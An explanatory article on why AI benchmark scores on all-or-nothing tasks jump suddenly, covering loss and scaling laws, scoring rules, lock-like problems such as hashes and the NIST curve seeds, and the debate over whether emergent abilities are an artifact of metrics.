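# All-or-nothing tasks and the predictability of sudden gains in AI capability

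## How model abilities are scored and forecast

An all-or-nothing task counts as solved only if every part of it is right. A combination lock is the usual example, because entering four correct digits out of five leaves it shut. When developers test AI systems on such tasks, scores can stay at zero for several successive models and then rise quickly. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict such a rise while the score is still zero, and about what they would need to measure to do so.

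As developers use more computation to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly. Their scores on a particular task may not improve as smoothly. Delphi, a series of models that the Marin project trained by one recipe at increasing scale and released openly, shows both patterns. According to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final text-prediction error, using 300 times less computation than that model's training run. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Every Delphi model trained with less than a tenth of the largest one's computation scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest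 scored 25.9%. Some researchers call an ability "emergent" when it appears suddenly in larger models after no sign of it in smaller ones.

### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (128,256 for Delphi) a probability of coming next. To produce text, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

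Suppose the right answer to a question is three tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 in turn. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.0005. Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the answer's log-likelihood, here about −7.6 using natural logarithms. Flipping the sign gives a measure of surprise. *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, an online demonstration that colours each token by how poorly the model predicted it, gives a token with probability 0.01 a surprise of 4.61.

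Loss is the average surprise per token over the text used for testing, so lower is better. In the three-token example it is 7.6 divided by 3, or about 2.5. Some researchers prefer perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.5 gives a perplexity of about 12, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

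Two features of loss matter for forecasting. It averages over a great deal of text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic, so a model could go from very poor to competent at word problems while its loss barely changed. Also, developers usually quote the pretraining loss, which they measure after the model has learned to predict text and before any further training. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to write code or solve science problems by rewarding good results.

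Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train or run a model. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of 9 × 10²² FLOPs, close to its nominal budget of 10²³.

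### From an answer to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. The simplest rule, exact match, gives one point for a fully correct answer and none otherwise. A solution that sets up a word problem properly but gets the last subtraction wrong therefore scores zero, the same as a nonsensical answer.

In multiple-choice tests, the model often doesn't write an answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual calculation. The evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to each option, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one, and counts the option with the largest as the model's choice. If the right option has a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong one has 0.03, the model scores zero. It still scores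 zero when the right option reaches 0.029. At 0.031 it scores one if the wrong option is still at 0.03, but that probability may also have changed.

Each step of this calculation weakens the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question tracked compute across a family of models. When they used the log-likelihood of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Including the wrong options in the calculation lowered that share to 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further. A model with no relevant knowledge scores about 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, so the flat part of the curve is at chance level instead of zero.

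Computer code needs another rule again, because countless different programs do the same job and comparing text with a model solution would fail most of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and counted a program as correct if it passed a set of automatic tests. The same paper popularised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Trying exactly k times gives a noisy figure, so the evaluator draws a larger number of samples n, counts the c correct ones, and computes the following, here in the form that *PythonSaga* (2024) gives:

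pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k samples from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to choose k samples from all n)

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn at random include no correct one. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems. If one of 200 samples for a problem is correct, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@100 is 50%, so the same model can look weak or fairly capable depending on k. If none is correct, the formula gives zero for every k.

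### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a score from compute, model size or amount of data. For loss, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

Here C is compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are constants that set how large the remaining loss is and how fast it shrinks. The exponent α tends to be small for language models, so large multiples of compute reduce the loss only modestly.

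Some invented numbers show why this is so useful. Take three models trained by the same recipe:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Drop from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.50 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 10²¹ | 2.14 | 0.16 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by four-fifths as much as the one before. If that pattern continues, the next two drops will be 0.128 and 0.102, giving a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs a loss of about 1.91. The same pattern implies a floor of 1.5. Three models trained with relatively little compute are enough to determine the formula's three constants, and the forecast extends to 100 times the most compute used for any of them. Real measurements are noisy, so forecasters want more than three models in practice. A series of models built for this purpose is called a scaling ladder, and Delphi is one example.

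Forecasts of this kind have a good record. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) presented early versions, fitting separate power laws for loss against model size, data and compute. OpenAI later used a formula with a floor to predict GPT-4's final loss on its internal code, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as highly accurate.

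Loss measurements predict other loss measurements very well, but they are a much weaker guide to what buyers care about, such as which of two models from different families will solve more problems. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web pages and compared that ranking with the models' results on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order.

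### S-curves and scores of zero

Accuracy cannot fall below zero or rise above 100%, so a straight line makes a poor model of it over any long range. Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead, an S-shape that is nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the base-ten logarithm of compute, m is the point where accuracy reaches 50%, and s sets the steepness. Some forecasters work in two stages. *Signal and Noise* (2025), for instance, predicts the loss on the correct answer from model size and data, then converts that loss to a benchmark score with a logistic curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the usual conversion from average loss assumes that the average contains everything relevant to every task and that a logistic curve is the right shape. A logistic curve is reasonable for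 a score that rises from chance to a ceiling, but the assumption about averages is much harder to defend.

Fitting the curve requires scores from the part where it bends. Suppose the models at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs all score zero on a test of a thousand questions. Here are three curves that agree with those results:

| Steepness s | 50% reached at | Accuracy at 10²¹ | at 10²² | at 10²³ | at 10²⁴ |
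|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10²² | 0.03% | 50% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 4 | 10²³ | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% |

At 10²¹ FLOPs, all of these curves imply about one correct answer per 3,000 questions, so the most likely score on a thousand-question test is zero whichever curve is true. The implied rates for smaller models are even lower. A flat line at zero also fits the data. With a hundred times more compute, the curves imply very different accuracies: nearly 100%, about 50% or close to zero.

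The curves differ within the range already tested, but the success rates there are too low for an ordinary test to detect. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the success rate is about one in 22,000 on the gentlest curve and one in 9 million on the steepest. The problem is therefore partly the limited resolution of the tests. A score of zero out of a thousand means that the success rate is probably below 0.3%, but when the ability will arrive depends on how far below.

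Forecasts based on small models' scores can be too high or too low. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the two smallest models of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, which both scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. On the Delphi ladder, the same kind of fit gave forecasts that were too low. When fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the curve predicted a GSM8K score 13 percentage points below the largest model's actual 25.9%, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only narrowed the gap to 12 points. The small Delphi models occasionally answered a question correctly, but some of those answers were presumably lucky, and lucky answers can distort a fit as badly as zeros can.

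Scores of zero make forecasting harder, but scores above zero do not guarantee a good forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how benchmark performance changes with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

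### What a useful forecast has to state

A forecast that someone can act on and later check includes the specific ability, the point at which it will appear and the likely error. "Models will get better at mathematics" is unlikely to be wrong, but it is too vague to be useful.

A forecast of a model's ability needs to specify the benchmark, the marking rule and the number of attempts, since pass@1 and pass@100 can differ by a factor of a hundred. It also needs to specify the version of the model, because months of reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly change a model's abilities, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect that change.

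A scaling law can forecast how much compute a gain will require, but not the date it will arrive. Predicting the date also requires a forecast of how fast developers will add compute and improve their methods, and that pace can change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend by date would have predicted the recent improvement far too late, even with a perfect formula relating loss to compute.

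People measure forecast error in different ways. *Signal and Noise* divides the size of the miss by the true value, which makes the 13-point miss on GSM8K an error of about 50%, compared with 0.2% for the Delphi loss forecast. Forecasts should also come with a range, and the customary ranges are probably too narrow. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* shows in a simulation that standard confidence intervals miss the true loss more often than they should when the forecast goes beyond the compute of the models used to make it. The usual method assumes that the formula is right, and a wrong formula causes the largest errors in extrapolation.

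Developers want such forecasts because a large training run gets one attempt, and they would like to know what it will produce before committing hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also like time to prepare safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A reliable forecast would ease this choice by supplying some of the evidence in advance.

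Developers have begun to discuss safety rules that use quantities they can forecast. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Loss suits this purpose because it changes steadily with compute and developers can estimate it before a training run. But governments worry about performance on specific tasks, such as hacking or weapons work, and some of these may behave more like GSM8K on the Delphi ladder than like loss.

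## What makes a task all-or-nothing

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. That takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

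Both safes have the same number of combinations, but one is practically impossible to open and the other is trivial, because the burglar can hear from the clicks that an unfinished attempt is correct so far. Simon thought that problem-solving in general also relies on signs of progress. A mathematician looking for a proof tries many paths, but checks each new expression for such signs and drops the paths that show none. Someone who has solved a similar problem can also narrow the search by starting with what worked before.

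Even sparse cues greatly reduce the number of tries needed. If the safe clicked only once, when the first five dials were all correct, the burglar would need about five billion tries to hear the click and another five billion to open the door. That total of ten billion is five billion times fewer than the silent safe requires.

### Four properties that often occur together

People call a task all-or-nothing for different reasons, and the reasons have different consequences for forecasting.

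Whoever marks the work decides whether to score it pass-or-fail. An examiner can give a single mark for a ten-part answer one year and one mark per part the next, with no change in what the pupils know. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't require perfection either. In a driving test, for example, most examiners allow a few minor faults.

A conjunction is a task that succeeds only if every part is right. If a bank customer gets one digit of an account number wrong, the money does not reach the right account, and scoring the attempt differently would not change that. Suppose a task has 20 independent parts. A model that gets each part right half the time completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. At 80% per part it succeeds 1.2% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 36% of the time. The whole-task score stays near zero while accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 80%, but anyone who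 can inspect the parts can see that improvement.

Some conjunctions are also lock-like, meaning that a nearly correct attempt looks no different from a completely wrong one. Simon's silent safe, for example, stays shut whether nine dials are right or none. It is lock-like because nothing shows which dials are right. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, the safe would no longer be lock-like, even with the same number of dials.

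Cryptography hides partial progress more thoroughly than the silent safe does. A locksmith could drill into the safe and look at the dials' mechanism, but a well-designed cipher has no hidden mechanism to expose. Its algorithm is public and attackers can run it as often as they like on their own computers, yet no known feasible computation reveals how close a guess is to the key. For the ciphers and hash functions in common use, nobody has proved that such a computation is impossible. Confidence in them rests on years of failed attacks.

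### Who can see the progress

Whether near misses can be distinguished from other misses also depends on the observer. An AI system has at least three observers: the solver, which is the model during an attempt; the learning algorithm, which adjusts the model during training; and an outside forecaster, who wants to know whether later models will succeed.

Reciting a ten-digit telephone number from memory can be all-or-nothing for the solver without being so for the learning algorithm or a forecaster. The solver gets no feedback when a single digit is right. But if the number appears in the training text, the learning algorithm compares the model's prediction with the correct digit at every position, so it gives partial credit for nine correct digits. A forecaster who has the number can also check the probability that the model gives to each correct digit, and may see those probabilities rise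 long before the model recites the whole number correctly.

A learning algorithm can get stuck even when a task offers clues to progress. Suppose an AI agent practises on the clicking safe and is rewarded only when the door opens. A burglar who understands the clicks could open it within an hour, but an untrained agent has no reason to pay attention to them and will probably never open the door by luck. If it never does, every attempt earns zero, so the learning algorithm cannot tell good attempts from bad ones. On some tasks, a learning algorithm gets no sign of progress even when it has all the correct answers. The standard example is parity, which means working out whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

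Forecasters sometimes have more information than the solver. When a computer tries a trillion keys in order, each failure rules out only one of them. But a forecaster who knows that the computer tests a billion keys a second can predict that it will finish within 17 minutes. So a lock-like task can be predictable if someone knows the size of the search and the speed of the searcher. Forecasters can also have less information than the solver, for instance when a company reports that its model failed but withholds the details of the attempts.

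*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) used an early computer model to show how a learning process can make progress even when partly correct attempts earn no reward. The model simulated organisms with a small neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one of the roughly one million possible wirings gave any advantage, and Hinton and Nowlan compared it to a needle in a haystack. Evolution by itself could not favor wirings that were closer to the correct one, because an organism with 19 correct connections had no more offspring than one with ten.

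Hinton and Nowlan then allowed genes to leave some connections undecided. Each organism spent its life trying random settings for these and stopped if it found the good network, which it had to be able to recognise. An organism with even one wrong gene could never succeed. One with no wrong genes and five undecided connections had only 32 settings to try and would almost certainly succeed early in its thousand guesses. With ten undecided connections, it had 1,024 settings to try and would fail more than a third of the time. Organisms that succeeded sooner had more offspring. The task was still all-or-nothing for each organism, but evolution could improve the genes gradually by favouring those that led to success in fewer guesses. Hinton and Nowlan likened this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

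In Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation, evolution never solved the problem without learning. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the results showed only that evolution favours the ability to learn, since many connections were still undecided when the runs ended. They ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. The fully correct set took over in about 17% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one in ten million without it. This answers the objection within the model, though Hinton and Nowlan had called their example extreme and unrealistic.

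### Five hard cases

Adding two twenty-digit numbers is a conjunction, because every digit of the answer has to be right. But it isn't lock-like, because a solver can check the sum column by column, and an evaluator who compares digits can easily tell an answer with one mistake from gibberish. Whether an answer is "nearly correct" depends on how distance is measured, and reasonable measures can disagree. If the right answer is 5,000, then 4,999 is off by only one, but none of its digits is correct.

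Guessing a password is supposed to be all-or-nothing, but careless programming can reveal when a guess is partly right. Suppose a login program compares the typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first character then takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can time the program precisely enough can therefore find the password one character at a time. For an eight-character password made from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, this takes at most 760 guesses, plus repeats to average out the noise. Without a precise enough timer, the attacker has to guess the whole password at once, from more than six million billion possibilities. Programmers remove this timing clue by making the comparison take the same time whatever the guess.

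Inverting a hash is close to a perfect example of an all-or-nothing task. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string of bits, and the task is to find the text from the string. SHA-1, a hash function that was once very common, produces 160 bits. Changing one letter of the text changes about half of them, so the hash of a nearly correct guess is no closer to the target than the hash of a random one. A forecaster can still estimate how long a search will take if the text comes from a list of known size, but the estimate is mostly guesswork if the text could be any English sentence.

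Factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it, depends on the method. Trial division is lock-like: if one of the factors is 17, dividing by 16 or 18 leaves a remainder that gives no hint of being close. The methods used for record-breaking factorisations instead collect "relations", equations that each contribute a little to the solution. A small example is 1,649:

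- 41² leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1,649, and 43² leaves 200.
- Neither remainder is a perfect square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² must leave the same remainder.
- This means that 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194.
- The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

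To factor a number with hundreds of digits, computers must gather many millions of relations and then combine them. They produce no factor until that last step, but the team running them knows roughly how many relations it will need. When it has half of them, it is about halfway through the gathering stage. Widely used encryption depends on factoring being hard, so a task can be extremely difficult without being lock-like.

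A mathematical proof with one invalid step proves nothing, and this applies equally to the proofs that AI models found for long-open problems in 2026. Mathematicians get some cues along the way, such as solving special cases or finding a lemma that reduces the problem to a simpler one, but these cues are less reliable than clicks. Proof-checking software can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it will help complete the proof, and a promising idea may look unworkable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an example from a closely related kind of work. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model was looking for weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of mathematical symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they didn't know whether that was possible.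 Two copies of the model investigated the idea that eventually worked, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other found a way to use it.

### The seeds of the US standard curves

For more than 25 years, cryptographers had a puzzle that looked like inverting a hash. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, equations used in many of the digital signatures that secure the web. Each equation contains a number computed by hashing a 160-bit "seed". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to produce weak curves. Cook writes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that this suspicion had some basis, because the NSA had put a backdoor in a different standard.

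In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the original phrases hashed to make the NIST elliptic curve seeds. The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, who recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda explains that the text probably included a counter, because only one hash in several hundred gives a usable curve. Nobody knew how the counter was written or whether the sentence ended with a full stop. A searcher who had the right joke but the wrong punctuation would get a hash that looked no better than one from a random phrase. Solinas himself had tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched.

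The seeds weren't hashes of phrases, so no phrase would ever have matched. *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an internal version of Claude worked out their real origin in less than half an hour. The model tested instead whether the seeds came from one of the ordinary random-number generators in 1990s programming libraries. Those generators compute each number from the previous one by simple arithmetic, so anyone who recovers a generator's internal state can run it backwards.

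This idea could be partly confirmed before the problem was solved. Claude wrote a program to check whether pieces of each seed looked like successive outputs of this kind of random number generator. In some seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. The odds of that happening by chance were 1 in 5,810, but a common generator called lrand48 always produces that pattern. The seeds of the main curves preserved fewer bits of each output, so Claude used a standard algebraic technique to recover the generator's state. It then ran the generator back to its starting point, which was the time on the computer's clock. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method.

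Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started on 16 August 1997. He wrote his own program to check the result. The longest run, for the curve P-224, reached its published seed at candidate 7,026. Someone who knew the method could therefore find any of the five main seeds by checking up to 7,026 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. That is at most about 450 billion candidates, which an ordinary computer can check, out of more than 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds.

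The small search also made a backdoor much less plausible. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had chosen the starting time deliberately, it would have had "barely 30 bits of freedom", or about a billion options. That is too few to aim for a rare kind of weak curve. It remains unclear why the program passed over some candidates that would have worked, including the 876th in the P-256 run.

Cook describes the search as largely brute force, with some cleverness in deciding what to try. The accounts of Owen and Antipov suggest that brute force mattered less, since the pattern in the bits pointed to the generator and most of the remaining work was algebra. In all of these accounts, choosing the right idea to test mattered a lot. The seeds were the same in 2026 as in 1997, and finding their source was lock-like only for people who thought they were looking for a phrase. Whether a task is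 lock-like depends on what structure the solver knows about and can use.

That makes "lock-like" a risky label to use in a forecast, because it can stop being true without warning. During the three years of Valsorda's bounty, outsiders saw only that nobody had claimed it. With no partial results to measure, they couldn't tell whether the puzzle was about to be solved or might last another 25 years.

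Cryptographers attack weakened versions of their own systems so that they can see progress toward a break. Someone guessing a key for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles data in ten rounds, gets no sign of how close a wrong guess was. But anyone can follow how many rounds the best published attack breaks and how much work it takes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made the best attacks on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical, since it requires the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, and the full ten rounds remain unbroken.

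Graded measures like these can also change suddenly when someone discovers new structure. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. Cryptographers believed that recovering a key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. In about 60 hours of work, Mythos Preview found the symmetry and used it to cut the number of steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of 67 million.

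## Emergent abilities and the argument that the scoring rule creates them

Most research on sudden gains in language models has dealt with simpler tasks than code-breaking, such as adding two three-digit numbers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives results on this task for several sizes of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. Accuracy was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Loss fell steadily over the same range.

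In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the definition most researchers now use. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of performance against scale, the curve stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

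Under this definition, the rise is both sharp and unpredictable. People often confuse these two properties, but either can occur without the other. Water boils abruptly, but at a temperature that anyone can look up, while a share price usually moves in small steps that very few people can forecast.

### The evidence in 2022

Wei and colleagues collected examples from published work on five families of models. Many of these examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved problems before the question and the model gets no further training. On a mixed set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, stayed close to zero until about 10²³ FLOPs. Similar jumps occurred at roughly the same scale on tasks that involved unscrambling the letters of a word or turning phonetic symbols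 into ordinary spelling.

These are some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Spotting toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
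| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling word meanings apart in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Adding one or two digits raised the compute threshold for arithmetic by a factor of 13. But GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the true threshold for the longer sums could lie anywhere in that gap.

On the test in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, so GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from its flat scores.

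Many more cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by researchers across the field. The BIG-bench team had devised a measure of "breakthroughness" for tasks on which performance leapt at some scale. According to Berti and colleagues, the team also noticed that the leaps disappeared when it gave partial credit, so the suspicion that scoring rules were involved is about as old as the evidence for sudden gains. Wei and colleagues partly shared this suspicion, writing that exact match on a long answer can make many small improvements look like one big one, and that the same may apply to multi-step problems when the scoring checks only the final answer. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

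Two of the 2022 paper's authors sorted BIG-bench's 210 tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent, 58 to improve smoothly and 45 to be flat, meaning that no model yet beat guessing. The other 40 were too noisy or fit none of these groups. The sorting took some judgment. Identifying chemical elements, for example, scored high on the BIG-bench authors' breakthroughness measure, but Wei and colleagues put it among the smooth tasks. A task's subject did little to predict its group. Arithmetic tasks were emergent less often than the authors expected, and a large share of the multi-step ones were still flat.

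Wei and colleagues listed 45 tasks on which performance had stayed flat and called them prime candidates for future emergence. These included sudoku, multi-step arithmetic and Python programming challenges. They were right that models would learn to program (Berti and colleagues cite a score of 93.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a different coding test), but the list was a weak forecast because it gave no thresholds at which the abilities would emerge.

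### How smooth improvement can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring rules into a small mathematical model. They start by supposing that the loss per token on the right answer falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as

loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The exact formula does not matter, so long as the decline is smooth. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right token, then

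p = e^(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the tester marks answers by exact match. If the right answer has L tokens, and getting one of them right has no bearing on the others, the chance of a perfect answer is

exact match ≈ p^L

The tester could instead use token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers that are too long or too short, the expected distance is

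edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give these results:

| Chance p of getting each token right | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model gets 1.5 more tokens right on average, but exact match rises by only 3 percentage points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the model gets one more token right on average, and exact match rises by 42 points. A tiny improvement in p raises exact match about 400 times as much at 0.9 as at 0.2.

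The curve looks even more abrupt in practice because tests have limited resolution and there are few large models. At p = 0.2, a model will usually score zero on a thousand questions. If a family has only one or two models on the steep part of the curve, the rise looks like a single leap.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition roughly illustrate the argument. If we treat each answer as three digits and assume that the model gets each one right independently, exact-match accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% for three successively larger models correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per tenfold increase in parameters, exact-match accuracy rises about three times as fast between the second and third models as between the first and second, while the implied accuracy per digit rises somewhat more slowly. The independence assumption is unproven, but the calculation shows that a rise from 8%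 to 80% doesn't require a sudden change in accuracy per digit.

On multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer whose probabilities multiply, the jump comes from the all-or-nothing mark for choosing the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this mark with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer. When that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the mark goes from zero to one, but the Brier score falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

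### Three tests of the argument

The first test used the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in early 2023, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked them to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

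That last result is probably the best evidence in the paper, since it could easily have contradicted the formula. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because each curve has only four points, and the models behind the last two differ in parameter count by a factor of 26. Berti and colleagues also find the edit-distance curves less regular than the paper describes. They object that the graph of the enlarged test uses a logarithmic axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks the same size as the earlier steps.

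For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if jumps came from the tasks and models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. They analyzed BIG-bench's published results with a score that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand. The researchers then took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice marking, and found that the jumps disappeared when they applied the Brier score to the same outputs.

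The 92% figure doesn't settle whether the metrics create the jumps. If most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway, most of the jumps would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Berti and colleagues also criticise the cut-off for counting a result as emergent, which they say was a score of 100. They give the example of four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its score is only 8.5. On the other side, Schaeffer and colleagues point out that there were many chances to find a jump by luck, since BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations.

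In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress images and rebuild them. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of images with an error below a fixed cut-off stayed near zero and then shot up. In another experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when marked on one image at a time, and abruptly when they had to classify three in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models.

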